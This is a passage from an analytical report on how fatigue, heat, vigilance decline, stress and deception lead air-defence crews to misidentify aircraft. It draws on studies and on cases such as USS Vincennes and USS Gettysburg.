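The teams stopped keeping the map, the part of their job that produced no immediate result, although nobody had told them to. A supervisor who checked only their calculations would have thought they were coping well. Belenky and colleagues give no error counts, so the size of the effect is unclear.

They found the same pattern in a friendly-fire incident in the 1991 Gulf War. A platoon of American Bradley fighting vehicles had halted for the night after more than 48 hours of operations with only snatches of sleep. At about one in the morning, hot spots appeared in the thermal sights and moved towards the American line. The crews only watched them until six Iraqi armoured vehicles drove into the position. In the fight that followed, Bradleys on the right of the line destroyed two on the left, whose crews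 escaped unhurt. The gunners aimed well but thought they were firing forwards. This account comes from interviews afterwards, nobody had measured the crews' sleep, and rested soldiers also lose their bearings at night, so the incident illustrates the laboratory findings but is weak evidence for them.

Sleep loss also impairs soldiers' shooting more when the task is unpredictable than when it is rehearsed. After 90 hours without sleep, a soldier could group shots on a fixed target as tightly as when rested, but performance against randomly appearing targets fell below 10% of the rested level. The National Research Council panel described a related sign of approaching failure, in which a soldier correctly identifies a distant enemy but overlooks a much closer one.

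Olsen, Pallesen and Espevik (2013), in *The impact of partial sleep deprivation*, tested 62 first-year cadets at the Royal Norwegian Naval Academy in a combat simulator, once rested and once after five days of averaging two and a half hours' sleep a day. After a briefing and 20 minutes' planning, each cadet had ten minutes to write down every problem that might arise. With sleep loss, the average number of tactical problems they listed fell from 4.70 to 3.51, and the number of moral problems, such as the risk of hitting civilians, fell from 2.96 to 2.02. These are medium effects (0.49 and 0.67 standard deviations).

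The problems that tired cadets did list were not significantly less important on average. Olsen and colleagues suggest that training had made spotting the most obvious ones almost automatic. A tired crew might still think of an attack from the expected direction but fail to consider that an airliner could be running late. The experimenters did not score how the cadets then fought, and they ran both sessions in the early afternoon, when people are far more alert than before dawn.

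An experiment on 49 West Point cadets tested the step of combining cues on its own. University of Texas at Austin's *Sleep deprivation negatively affects split second decision making study shows* (2009) reports that the cadets did a classification task twice, 24 hours apart. The 28 who slept between sessions improved from 74% correct to 78.3%, while the 21 who stayed awake got worse by 2.4 points. This was a modest loss after one night without sleep, on an abstract task with nothing at stake.

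Researchers disagree about whether tired people protect their accuracy by slowing down. Belenky and colleagues say they usually do, and estimate that useful mental work falls by 25% for each day awake. Lim and Dinges found no difference between the losses in speed and in accuracy. The answer probably depends partly on who sets the pace. A clerk can take longer over a sum to get it right, but an operator with six minutes before an aircraft is overhead has little time to slow down.

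### Heat, thirst and exertion

Operators may overheat in any climate because suits that protect against chemical weapons trap heat. The National Research Council panel noted that sweat can blur a display and that a soldier may miss information while wiping it away. Experimenters must rule out these physical effects before attributing errors to heat's effects on the brain.

During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth tested experienced wireless operators as they took down Morse code in a hot room. They made about 12 mistakes an hour at 79°F (26°C), about 17 at 92°F (33°C) and about 95 at 97°F (36°C). These are effective temperatures, which take account of humidity. The heat affected the most skilled operators least.

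This sharp break fits the limits that the National Research Council panel recommended. In moderate heat, the body keeps its core temperature steady and people can think normally. In greater heat, core temperature rises, and performance falls sooner as the surroundings get hotter. Pilcher, Nadler and Busch (2002) pooled experiments on hot and cold conditions and found that performance fell by an average of about 15% in the hottest band, at or above 32°C on an index that combines heat, humidity, sun and wind. Performance fell by about 14% in the coldest band, at or below 10°C.

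*Physiological challenges in harsh environments* describes a milder result. Volunteers exercised repeatedly in the heat until they were dehydrated and close to their maximum heart rate. Their mood became much worse, but their cognition held up. According to the military medical chapter *Psychological Aspects of Military Performance in Hot Environments*, a person's response depends partly on skill, motivation, personality and whether the task is done alone or in a crew. A single temperature limit for all operators would therefore be too strict for some and too lax for others.

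Dehydration has a small effect of its own on cognitive performance. Wittbrodt and Millard-Stafford (2018) pooled 33 studies with 413 people in total and found an average drop of 0.21 standard deviations. The drop was larger in people who had lost more than 2% of their body weight in water.

The effects of hard physical work are difficult to separate from those of hunger, since soldiers on field exercises seldom eat as much as they burn. *Energy Deficiency in Soldiers* reports that vigilance, memory and reasoning worsened after many specialist training courses but did not change after others. It also reports improvement during US Army basic training, where recruits were also learning and getting fitter. In laboratory studies, two days of too little food impaired thinking only while people exercised. In another trial, extra carbohydrate kept soldiers vigilant through a day of simulated operations.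 Food and water probably matter most to a soldier carrying a display on foot and least to an operator at a console in an air-conditioned room.

### Quiet watches

Long watches can make people miss rare signals, a problem Britain's Royal Air Force met when its airborne radar operators began to miss submarines. In *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search*, Mackworth (1948) had volunteers watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial in small steps, one each second, and press a key when it made a double step, which happened rarely and at irregular intervals. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second, after which performance declined only slightly until the end of the two-hour watch. This decline in detection is called the vigilance decrement, and it can occur without sleep loss.

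*Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews, 2008) argues that people detect less as a watch goes on because watching uses up a limited supply of attention, even when the display is quiet. Psychologists had long attributed the decline to boredom and too little stimulation. People rate such tasks as very demanding and report more distress afterwards, and the speed of blood flow to the brain falls along with their detections. If the paper is right, automating most of an operator's job could leave the remaining watch as tiring as before.

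The vigilance decrement sometimes reflects a greater reluctance to report signals rather than poorer perception. In many experiments, hits and false alarms both fall as the watch goes on, which suggests that operators have adopted a stricter criterion. This can be reasonable once they have learned that signals are rare, because the optimal criterion (beta) is then higher. Sensitivity is more likely to fall when events come quickly and operators must compare each one with a standard held in memory. McCarley and Yamani (2021) found signs of a stricter criterion, lower sensitivity and more lapses of attention in a single task.

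Hancock (2013) questioned how much of the vigilance decrement occurs outside the laboratory. He argued that experimenters help create it by forcing people to stare at displays they did not choose and have no reason to care about. Real watchkeepers talk, move about and do other jobs. Their signals are also much rarer than those in Mackworth's experiments, so it is hard to measure how many they miss.

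In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Cummings and colleagues (2013) simulated something closer to a drone crew's shift. Thirty volunteers each supervised a group of simulated drones for four hours with very little to do. The best performer paid the most attention, but the next four scored almost as well despite spending about 30% of the time on distractions such as phones, books and snacks. A little distraction may help people get through an uneventful shift. However, the volunteers were not military crews, and no adversary was trying to evade detection.

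### Several strains at once

Military training courses combine all these strains. Lieberman and colleagues (2002) tested 68 US Navy SEAL trainees during "Hell Week", after about 72 hours of almost no sleep, cold and wet conditions, and constant physical demands. They became worse at spotting faint signals, reacting to them and learning new sequences, and their mood deteriorated.

Lieberman and colleagues (2005) studied experienced officers because trainees might do badly from being young and new to such hardship. The 31 officers came from an elite US Army unit and had served for nine years on average. During a 53-hour combat exercise in the heat, they slept for about three hours in total and lost about four kilograms, most of it water. Their vigilance, reaction time, memory and reasoning all got much worse, and the researchers reported that the decline was greater than alcohol intoxication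 or sedatives typically cause. The officers' experience did not protect them on these computerised tests, but the researchers did not score their tactical decisions, where it might have helped more.

*Decision Making by Military Students Under Severe Stress* (Larsen, 2001) tested whether cadets would fire on people. Near the end of a Norwegian combat course, after several days with almost no sleep, 44 cadets received an order to fire on a range where they expected dummies. People had taken the dummies' places, and staff had secretly made the weapons safe. More than half of the cadets pulled the trigger.

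Exhaustion may explain this, but so may obedience, or a sensible belief that instructors would never put people on a live range. Without a rested group given the same order, the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. FFI, Norway's defence research institute, has followed such courses since the early 1970s. They involve about a week of hard exercise with little food or sleep, and the bodily changes take two to three months to disappear completely.

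None of the three studies shows which stressor impaired performance. The National Research Council panel warned that the combined effect of several stressors cannot be inferred from the effect of each alone. To separate the effects of sleep loss and heat, experimenters would have to vary the two separately in the same trial, which they have rarely done.

### Misjudging one's own tiredness

Van Dongen, Maislin and colleagues (2003), in *The Cumulative Cost of Additional Wakefulness*, limited groups of healthy adults to four, six or eight hours in bed for 14 nights. By the end, those on four or six hours did as badly on some tests as people who had gone one or two nights without sleep. Their lapses of attention kept increasing throughout, but their ratings of their own sleepiness rose for a few days and then almost levelled off. They seem to have got used to feeling sleepy.

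However, Baranski, Pigeau and Angus (1994) found that sleep-deprived people's confidence in individual answers on mental tests still tracked their accuracy. Both results can hold, because people can judge an answer they have just given, but after a lapse they have no answer to judge. An operator who missed a height reading does not know there was one, and may be rightly confident in a conclusion that follows from the remaining evidence.

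People also differ a great deal in how much sleep loss harms them, and these differences are stable, so a captain's ability to cope on four hours' sleep is a poor guide to how the rest of the crew will cope. In 14-day exercises at the US Army's National Training Center, Belenky and colleagues found that soldiers in squads and vehicle crews slept seven to eight hours a night, while battalion and brigade staffs slept little more than four. The junior soldiers improved over the two weeks while the senior ones deteriorated, so those with the authority to order a handover were the least fit to judge whether they needed one.

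Hours awake and time of day are therefore a better basis for handing over, or for accepting a second opinion from a colleague or software, than how operators say they feel. Operators who don't feel impaired have no obvious reason to want a second opinion, and if they do ask for one, they may be too tired to check it.

### What caffeine, naps and watch schedules recover

In the SEAL experiment, the trainees received a placebo or 100, 200 or 300 mg of caffeine. The *International society of sports nutrition position stand* on caffeine reports that the two larger doses improved vigilance and reaction time. The effect was strongest after one hour, and some of it lasted for eight hours. Caffeine did not change the trainees' marksmanship. In other field trials, soldiers who took 600 to 800 mg of caffeine in gum maintained or improved their vigilance, including on observation tasks that required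 them to lie still for long periods.

Repeated doses of caffeine work over several nights. Kamimori, McLellan and colleagues (2014), in *Caffeine improves reaction time, vigilance and logical reasoning*, gave 20 Special Forces soldiers either a placebo or four 200 mg doses a night for three nights, with a four-hour sleep each afternoon. Caffeine improved all three, but made no difference to live-fire shooting in which the soldiers had to tell friend from foe. With ten soldiers in each group, a modest benefit to shooting could have gone undetected. The US Army's guidance is more cautious, at 100 mg every two hours or 200 mg every four, according to a second *International society of sports nutrition position stand*, on nutrition for soldiers and emergency workers.

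Killgore and colleagues (2007) kept volunteers awake for 75 hours and had them draw cards from four decks, two of which lost money over time. Rested people learn to avoid the losing decks, but the sleep-deprived volunteers increasingly chose them, and caffeine did not help. An operator on caffeine may notice a new track promptly but still weigh the evidence about it badly.

Sleep restores more when it is continuous. Bonnet (1987) sounded tones every two or three minutes through the night, and people woke unrefreshed although their total sleep was nearly normal. This happened even when the tones changed their brain waves without waking them. Belenky and colleagues think this explains why commanders who napped for four hours in a corner of a noisy command post felt no better. A short nap in a quiet place can help. Rosekind and colleagues (1994) gave long-haul airline pilots a 40-minute rest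 in their seats. Those who napped slept for 26 minutes on average and were more alert through descent and landing than pilots who did not nap. But people are often groggy for some minutes after waking, so a crew that wakes an operator to identify an aircraft six minutes away may get little benefit from the nap.

Cutting everyone's sleep to get more work done fails within days. Belenky and colleagues describe a US Army model of an artillery company, which predicted that for the first two or three days, a unit sleeping four hours a night would deliver more accurate fire than one sleeping seven, but less after that. The model extrapolates from volunteers who had no sleep at all, so it is uncertain when the advantage would reverse.

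The timing of sleep affects performance, as does its length. Shattuck and Matsangas (2016) studied sailors in the reactor department of the aircraft carrier USS Nimitz, who stood watch for five hours and then had ten off. This schedule moves the sailors' sleep to a different time each day, and the body clock can't adjust quickly enough. They did worse on the Psychomotor Vigilance Test than on a schedule of six hours on and 18 off, which let them sleep at the same time every day.

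Shorter watches address the vigilance decrement more directly. Mackworth found that people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest did not show it. A ship would need more trained operators to work this way, and each change of watch has a drawback, because the person taking over has not seen how the tracks on the display got there.

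## How crews settle on a wrong identification

An operator who comes on watch takes over the tracks on the display and their labels, usually without the evidence behind those labels. If a label is wrong, someone has to notice and say so before the crew acts on it. Crews on some of the world's best-equipped ships have failed to do this while their own screens showed contrary data. Investigators have usually established what happened in these cases but have often disagreed about why.

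### How a first label survives

A crew with good reason to expect an attack should be quicker to suspect an unknown aircraft, because the base rate of hostile tracks really is higher. Bayes' rule, written in odds, shows where that expectation belongs:

odds of hostile after the cues = odds before × weight of first cue × weight of second cue × …

A cue's weight is how many times more probable the cue is from a hostile aircraft than from a harmless one. A weight above 1 raises the odds that the aircraft is hostile, and a weight below 1 lowers them. If the cues are independent, multiplying the starting odds by each cue's weight gives the updated odds. Expectations belong in the starting odds, and a crew goes wrong when it lets them change the weights too.

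Suppose the crew of the warship in the strait gives an unknown aircraft even odds of being hostile and then receives four cues. The weights below are invented.

| Cue | Weight on its own | Weight when the crew reads it to fit "hostile" |
|---|---|---|
| No answer to radio warnings | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Civil IFF code | 0.25 | 1, because a fighter can send one too |
| Position inside a civil air corridor | 0.5 | 1, because an attacker might hide there |
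| Height | 0.2, climbing | 4, misread as descending |

The probability that the aircraft is hostile falls from 50% to about 4% with the first set of weights and rises to 86% with the second.

Crews can usually justify the two middle changes, since some fighters send civil codes and an attacker may well use an air corridor. But airliners produce both cues far more often than attackers do, so the weights should move towards 1 without reaching it. The misread height is an error, though people who expect a dive are less likely to catch it.

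A label seems better supported as more people repeat it, even if they add no new evidence. If three operators independently read a descent from their own instruments, and each report has a weight of 4, the captain can multiply the weights to get 64. If two of them are repeating the first, the combined weight is still 4. The captain hears three confident reports over the internal voice circuit in both cases. A data link can have the same effect between ships.

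Crews can also misunderstand a message that they hear correctly. During a NATO exercise in October 1992, an officer aboard the aircraft carrier USS Saratoga gave a firing order as part of the drill. Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Missile Firing Mishap* recounts that one operator relayed the order to the man at the firing console, who announced that he was preparing to fire, received an acknowledgement and launched two missiles. The officer was horrified to learn of the launch. The missiles hit a Turkish destroyer, the Muavenet, and killed five of its crew. Every message had got through, but the man at the console thought the order was real, while the officer had meant it as part of the drill.

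### What stress does to a team

Stress may make it harder for a crew to correct such mistakes. Stress narrows individuals' attention, and Driskell, Salas and Johnston (1999), in *Does Stress Lead To A Loss Of Team Perspective?*, tested whether it also leads people to focus on their own task and lose sight of the team's. They found that people under stress had a narrower team perspective and that their teams performed worse.

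When the experimenters then controlled statistically for team perspective, the effect of stress on performance became much weaker, as one would expect if stress harms teams largely by making members focus on themselves rather than the team. However, the experimenters imposed the stress but only measured team perspective, so something else that stress changes, such as members' effort, could have lowered both perspective and performance.

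In an earlier experiment, reported in *Group Decision Making Under Stress*, Driskell and Salas (1991) found that stress made both leaders and members more receptive to what others told them. This might seem to contradict the experiment above. Many organisational theorists had expected leaders to listen less, claiming that control passes to the top under stress.

The two findings are compatible, because accepting information that someone offers differs from noticing that a colleague needs it. A stressed operator may keep a doubt to himself because he is absorbed in his own console, while a stressed captain readily accepts whatever he hears. If the captain hears only the wrong label, his receptiveness makes things worse. Ellis (2003) found that stress harmed how team members coordinated to get information from one another, and that the harm depended partly on how much information they had shared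 beforehand. A crew that has discussed the expected air traffic before a watch may therefore cope better than one that has to ask about it during an attack.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, then the most advanced air-defence system at sea. In *The Fog of War*, Cox (2018) reconstructed the events of that morning for the US Navy's history office, which he directed.

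The crew had reasons to expect an attack from the air. An Iraqi jet had hit the frigate USS Stark in the Gulf in May 1987, killing 37 sailors. More recently, Iran had moved three F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, on the strait. The United States had sold Iran the F-14s without the equipment to attack ships. No intelligence showed that Iran had added such equipment, but American analysts thought it possible.

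On the morning of the 3rd, an Iranian Revolutionary Guard speedboat fired ten machine-gun rounds ahead of the cruiser's helicopter. Captain Will Rogers headed for the boats at full speed and entered Iranian waters, against standing orders. Two boats turned towards the American ships, and Rogers got permission to fire from an admiral who did not know where the cruiser was.

Vincennes opened fire at 0943, shooting almost 100 rounds from its five-inch guns and sinking two boats. The Iranians fired back with machine guns, to no effect.

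At 0947, Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners shared with the air force. The regular Sunday service to Dubai, a trip of about half an hour, was 27 minutes late. The pilot, who did not know there was a battle under his route, flew slightly off the centre of the civil corridor but well inside it.

The cruiser's radar detected the aircraft shortly after take-off. The ship also received an IFF reply in Mode 2, which only military aircraft use. The reply most likely came from an F-14 on the ground, but an operator attached it to the departing airliner. Aegis also picked up the airliner's own reply in Mode 3, the civil mode. The officer coordinating air defence knew that Iranian military aircraft replied in both modes, so the civil reply did not make him doubt the military one.

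He did have a sailor make a further check for the flight in the published schedule, but the sailor told him it was not listed. Cox blames the sailor's error on the poor light in the combat information centre, the time difference between Bandar Abbas and Dubai, and the flight's late departure.

Rogers was still fighting the boats when he heard that an Iranian F-14 had taken off and was heading for his ship. At that moment his forward gun jammed. He ordered a hard turn so that the rear gun could fire at the boats, and the ship leaned so far that loose objects flew across the combat information centre.

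All ten radio warnings went unanswered. Seven were sent on the military distress frequency and three on the international one. None were sent on the air traffic control frequencies, although the pilot spent much of the flight talking to controllers. He may not have heard the warnings, or may not have realised they were for him.

Rogers then asked for an update on the aircraft by its track number, 4474. The combat information centre answered that 4474 was descending at 450 knots. This was correct, but 4474 was no longer the airliner. The frigate USS Sides had been following the same aircraft as track 4131, and when Aegis matched the two tracks, it kept 4131. The computer had then reused 4474 for an American jet over the Gulf of Oman that was descending towards its carrier. The airliner, now track 4131, was still climbing at about 360 knots.

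Rogers began the sequence of orders to fire as the aircraft came within 10 nautical miles, or about 100 seconds' flying time. Both missiles hit. Roberts (1992), in *Reconstructing Combat Decisions*, puts the interception eight nautical miles from the ship, at 13,500 feet and at about 1054 local time. That is apparently 0954 on Cox's clock, seven minutes after take-off. (The sailor with the flight schedule had faced the same sort of discrepancy.)

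Commander David Carlson, aboard Sides, decided that the aircraft was an airliner, although he too had heard that it was an F-14. After getting no answer to his warnings, he had pointed his missile radar at it, because a fighter's warning receiver would detect the beam and its pilot would probably react. The aircraft did not react. His ship also picked up none of the emissions typical of an F-14, and its radar showed the aircraft climbing steadily.

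Carlson's test was useful because a fighter and an airliner would have responded to it differently, whereas both might have ignored a radio call. But he assumed that the Aegis cruiser had better information than he did, so he did not pass on his assessment, and Rogers never heard that another captain looking at the same aircraft disagreed with him.

### Stress, track numbers or command

Five people at separate consoles aboard Vincennes remembered the aircraft descending, but the ship's tapes showed it climbing throughout. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, could not explain this and asked for a medical team. He then concluded that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data might have played a major role. He called this distortion "scenario fulfillment", in which people make evidence fit a story they already believe.

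The medical team, a psychiatrist and a psychologist, spent three of its allotted thirty days with the crew. Rogers, who had an obvious interest in quoting them, writes in his memoir that they thought it "highly implausible" that five or more people, some with combat experience, would all make the same perceptual mistake.

Roberts traced how Fogarty's tentative explanation came to be treated as fact. In October 1988, five psychologists testified to Congress for the American Psychological Association. Relying on Fogarty's report and its endorsements, they said that failings of judgement under stress had "clearly contributed" to the shooting. Congress then funded a research programme on tactical decisions under stress, and its researchers used Vincennes as an example. The case is therefore poor independent evidence that stress impairs a crew, because nobody measured the crew's stress and the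 later accounts derive from one another.

*Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a master's thesis that Roberts supervised, argued for the track-number explanation. Dotterway compared the heights, ranges and speeds on the tapes with those that witnesses remembered. She found that the comparison supported Rogers's claim that the crew had been reading the data for a second aircraft, an A-6 attack jet from the carrier Forrestal. She thought stress mattered less than the crew's failure to tell the two aircraft apart. In her view, the crew would normally have sorted out the track numbers but had only about three minutes. Her evidence included interviews with Rogers, who had proposed the explanation.

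If all five people saw the same wrong number, that would explain their shared mistake better than five separate distortions would. But they might also have influenced one another. The formal hearings began ten days after the shooting, and by then people who had heard somebody call out "descending" could have remembered seeing it for themselves. The tapes held radar data and radio traffic but not the crew's internal conversations, so no one can now check this.

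The displays probably made the confusion harder to catch. The large screens showed a track's position but not its altitude, so operators had to read the altitude as a number on a smaller display and compare it with earlier readings. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, raised this problem when he endorsed Fogarty's report, and it became one subject of later display research. Because Aegis had recorded the climb correctly, some writers have instead treated the case as an example of people disregarding correct data from a machine.

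Other critics blame the captain. Cox reports that officers from other ships thought Rogers had brought the trouble on himself by being aggressive. Vincennes was known as a "robo-cruiser", and a camera team aboard filmed the crew cheering and shouting as if at a football match. John Barry and Roger Charles, who investigated the case for *Newsweek* and ABC in 1992, blamed the shootdown on an overeager captain and a panicked crew, and said a cover-up followed.

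A swapped track number can explain the reported descent, but not why the crew already believed that the aircraft was an F-14. That belief came from the misattributed Mode 2 reply, and the crew held on to it despite the aircraft's civil IFF code and its position in a civil corridor. Expectation explains this fairly well, whether or not the crew was under stress. Rogers's decision to chase the speedboats helps explain why they expected a fighter and why he had so little attention to spare. Fogarty thought that a correct reading of the height would probably not have changed the outcome. If he was right, the IFF error and the missed schedule entry did more harm than the mistaken report of a descent.

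Early official statements made the case harder to reconstruct. Officials first said that the airliner was outside its corridor and diving, and that the cruiser was in international waters defending a merchant ship. All of these claims were false. Roberts also reports Barry and Charles's complaint that the investigators never interviewed some key witnesses, including commanders aboard the Forrestal.

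Admiral Fogarty concluded that Rogers had acted prudently, given the information he used, the time he had and his belief that his ship was in danger. Fogarty recommended no disciplinary action. The Defense Secretary approved the findings with his senior officers' changes. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) includes his instruction to withdraw an administrative censure of one person.

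### USS Gettysburg

Thirty-six years later, the Navy was less forgiving of a captain who fired on American aircraft. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first destroyed a jet after its two crew had ejected, and the second narrowly missed another. The Navy published a heavily redacted investigation in December 2025.

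The Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, had tried to attack US Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023. On the evening before the shooting, Truman's aircraft struck Houthi targets, and the Houthis replied with drones and missiles sooner than the Americans had expected. Commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. According to Air Force Times, the reassignment surprised Gettysburg's captain, who called his superiors to object.

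He was responsible for the air defence of the whole group, but TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that his cruiser had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had taken no part in planning the strikes. It had returned to the Red Sea a few days earlier.

Several of the systems that might have identified the jets were working badly:

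- Link 16, the data link between the ships and aircraft, had been dropping out for weeks and failed for about three hours that evening.
- The ship's IFF equipment had intermittent faults, such as showing old data or failing to match replies to the right tracks.
- The crew had reduced the main radar's coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shooting.
- The radar aircraft overhead had trouble with its own radar.

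The Washington Times (2025) reports that the watch changed while the jets were on their way back, and that nobody told the new operators about the IFF fault. The operators saw the jets as unknown contacts and, because they trusted the equipment, had no reason to discount the missing friendly replies.

The crew also believed that every friendly aircraft had already landed. This was more harmful than an ordinary expectation because it ruled out "friendly" entirely. In the formula, prior odds of zero stay at zero whatever the cues. A jet coming in to land on a carrier flies towards the ships and loses height, which a crew that has ruled out friendly aircraft may easily mistake for an attack. The crew classed the jets as anti-ship cruise missiles.

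The ship fired the two missiles within about a minute. The crew of the first jet thought at first that the ship was firing at a drone, then saw the missile turn towards them and ejected. The crew of the second jet saw the explosion, switched on their afterburners and kept their hands near the ejection handles. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them. The ship also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

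Others in the strike group had information that could have prompted a warning. As the engagement began, the group's legal officer noticed friendly symbols on what the display had shown as a missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the group's battle watch did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. Aboard the cruiser, people either ignored calls to cease fire or did not hear them, and the published findings do not establish which. The difference matters because ignoring a call is a problem of authority or trust, while missing one may just be the result of too much noise on the circuit.

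U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists three contributing causes: too little training together, a lack of cohesion in the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup means subordinates speak up when they think something is wrong and keep at it until somebody responds. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* adds that investigators faulted people throughout the chain of command for missing warning signs, not voicing concerns and trusting the ship's data too much.

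Fatigue may also have been a factor, since it was around two in the morning local time. But Fleet Forces Command's summary does not list it as a cause, so the case is weak evidence about the effects of tiredness.

The investigators concluded that Gettysburg's captain had low situation awareness, that his team had been unable to help him regain it, and that his decision to fire was neither reasonable nor prudent. They judged the decision against all the information available to him, whereas Fogarty had judged Rogers by the information he actually used. The tapes showing a climb and the civil IFF code would have counted against Rogers under the Gettysburg standard. Gettysburg's captain might have had a better defence under Fogarty's standard, since his crew gave him a wrong picture. Whether a crew's failure to pass on information excuses the captain therefore depends on the standard used.

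The Gettysburg findings also placed some of the blame outside the ship. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess how much risk had built up in the strike group from poor equipment and limited practice.

### Flight 752, Kuwait and the cases nobody investigates

In January 2020, Iran's Revolutionary Guard shot down a Ukrainian airliner that had just left Tehran, killing 176 people. Hughes's *Remember when the US shot down Iran's airliner?* discusses the case alongside Vincennes. Iran had fired missiles at American bases in Iraq a few hours earlier and was expecting retaliation, but it had not closed its airspace. Iranian investigators said the crew of a mobile missile launcher had not properly realigned it after moving it, so the aircraft directions on its display were off by more than 100 degrees. They also said the operator had fired without a reply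 from his commanders. Canada and Ukraine rejected the Iranian account as incomplete.

If the account is right, the airliner appeared to be approaching from a direction no airliner would come from. The operator would then have read a false display fairly accurately, unlike the crew of the Vincennes, whose system had recorded the airliner correctly. Both crews lacked an outside check when they needed one.

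Much less is known about the three American F-15E fighters that Kuwait shot down in March 2026, during the US campaign against Iran. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, confirmed the basic facts within a day. Its *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributes the losses to a mistake by Kuwaiti air defences during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew ejected safely. Kuwait acknowledged the incident, and an investigation began.

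The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026) relays a fuller account that unnamed sources gave the Wall Street Journal. The sources said a single Kuwaiti pilot in an F/A-18 fired three missiles at the three jets, soon after an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a port in Kuwait. They had seen or heard about initial incident reports, which are often wrong, as the first reports on Vincennes were. Central Command declined to say whether a Kuwaiti aircraft was involved. If the account is true, one wrong identification probably led to all three losses, so they shouldn't count as three separate errors.

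Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reports that the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, counts all three US F-15Es as friendly-fire losses. This confirms that friendly fire destroyed the jets but doesn't explain why it happened. No final report seems to have appeared by early October 2026.

All four shootings took place while the side that fired was under attack or expecting one. Laboratory evidence gives some reason to believe that expecting an attack makes crews much more likely to shoot the wrong aircraft, but these four cases can't show how much more likely. If crews expected an attack on 90% of the occasions when they had weapons ready, about 90% of mistaken shootings would involve a crew that expected an attack, even if expectation made no difference.

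To estimate how often crews misidentify aircraft, investigators would also have to count the tracks that crews identified correctly, and those rarely lead to an inquiry. The day before Vincennes shot down the airliner, another American cruiser, USS Halsey, warned two Iranian aircraft near the strait, and they turned away. The Red Sea campaign comes closer to allowing a comparison, because more than 30 American warships took part and the Navy found that the IFF problem aboard Gettysburg affected other ships too. But investigators would still need to know how many friendly aircraft those ships tracked and left alone.

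## Deceptive data: decoys, false signals and manipulated inputs

The crews in the shootings described above made their mistakes without being deceived by an opponent. The crew of the Vincennes, for example, accidentally attributed a stray Mode 2 reply to an airliner. An opponent who knew what that crew feared could have caused the same mistake on purpose and chosen when it happened.

### Why agreement between sensors can mislead

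Noise and faults cause random errors, so two sensors seldom have the same error at the same time. A deceiver chooses the error, and can make it the same on every sensor and match it to what the operator already expects to see.

Suppose an operator has three cues, each of which looks harmless for 90% of harmless aircraft and, by accident, for 10% of hostile ones. If the cues' errors are independent, three harmless-looking cues together favour "harmless" by 9 × 9 × 9, or 729 to 1. But if one hostile aircraft in 20 can fake all three, slightly more than 5% of hostile aircraft will produce the same evidence, which then favours "harmless" by only about 14 to 1.

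| Cues, all looking harmless | Weight if errors are accidental | Weight if one hostile aircraft in 20 fakes the cues |
|---|---|---|
| One | 9 | 6 |
| Three | 729 | 14 |
| Four, all of which the attacker can fake | 6,561 | 13 |
| Four, one of which the attacker cannot fake | 6,561 | 129 |

The weight can't rise above 20, however many fakeable cues the operator adds. A fourth fakeable cue does not raise it at all, but a fourth cue that the attacker cannot fake multiplies it by nine. The one-in-20 figure is invented, and in a real war the operator would not know the true figure.

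Operators also have trouble noticing deception because their equipment so often goes wrong without it. Endsley and Jones, in *Disruptions, Interruptions and Information Attack*, point out that sources disagree, messages arrive late and computers crash on ordinary days. An operator who can explain an oddity as maintenance may never consider an attack. Operators who settle on that explanation tend to explain away later signs of an attack too, much as the crew of the Vincennes explained away a civil IFF code.

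Endsley and Jones's model also covers attacks that leave most of the data true. An opponent can bury the important report under too many others, or interrupt the operator so often that they lose track of what they were doing. Corrupting a few reports can make an operator distrust a whole source and then waste time checking good information or hesitate to act on it. Endsley and Jones called the model preliminary. They built it from earlier research and from watching people whose job was to detect such attacks, rather than from an experiment.

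### Decoys, camouflage and jamming

Camouflage makes a real object hard to detect against its background. A decoy makes identification hard instead. The radar detects something, and the operator has to work out whether it matters.

Russia has used decoys on a large scale against Ukraine. The Associated Press reported in November 2024 that unarmed decoys made up more than half of the drones heading for Ukrainian targets, and that the defenders' radar could not show which drones carried explosives. In September 2025 about twenty Russian drones crossed into Poland, where NATO fighters shot some down. Several of the drones Poland recovered were Gerberas, cheap decoys made largely of foam and plywood. Some Gerberas carry a camera or a small warhead, so even a crew that recognises the type can't safely ignore it.

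A decoy can work even on a crew that knows about decoys. Suppose 100 drones approach, 50 of them armed, and the defenders have 60 interceptors that never miss. If they can't tell the drones apart, they will destroy about 30 armed ones and let 20 through. If a second sensor flags 80% of the armed drones and 20% of the decoys, they can fire at the 50 flagged drones, use the last ten interceptors on the rest at random, and let only about eight armed drones through. Without that sensor, firing at a probable decoy may still be the right decision, since the drone might be the one that hits a power station, but the attacker gains either way because the defenders have used up an interceptor.

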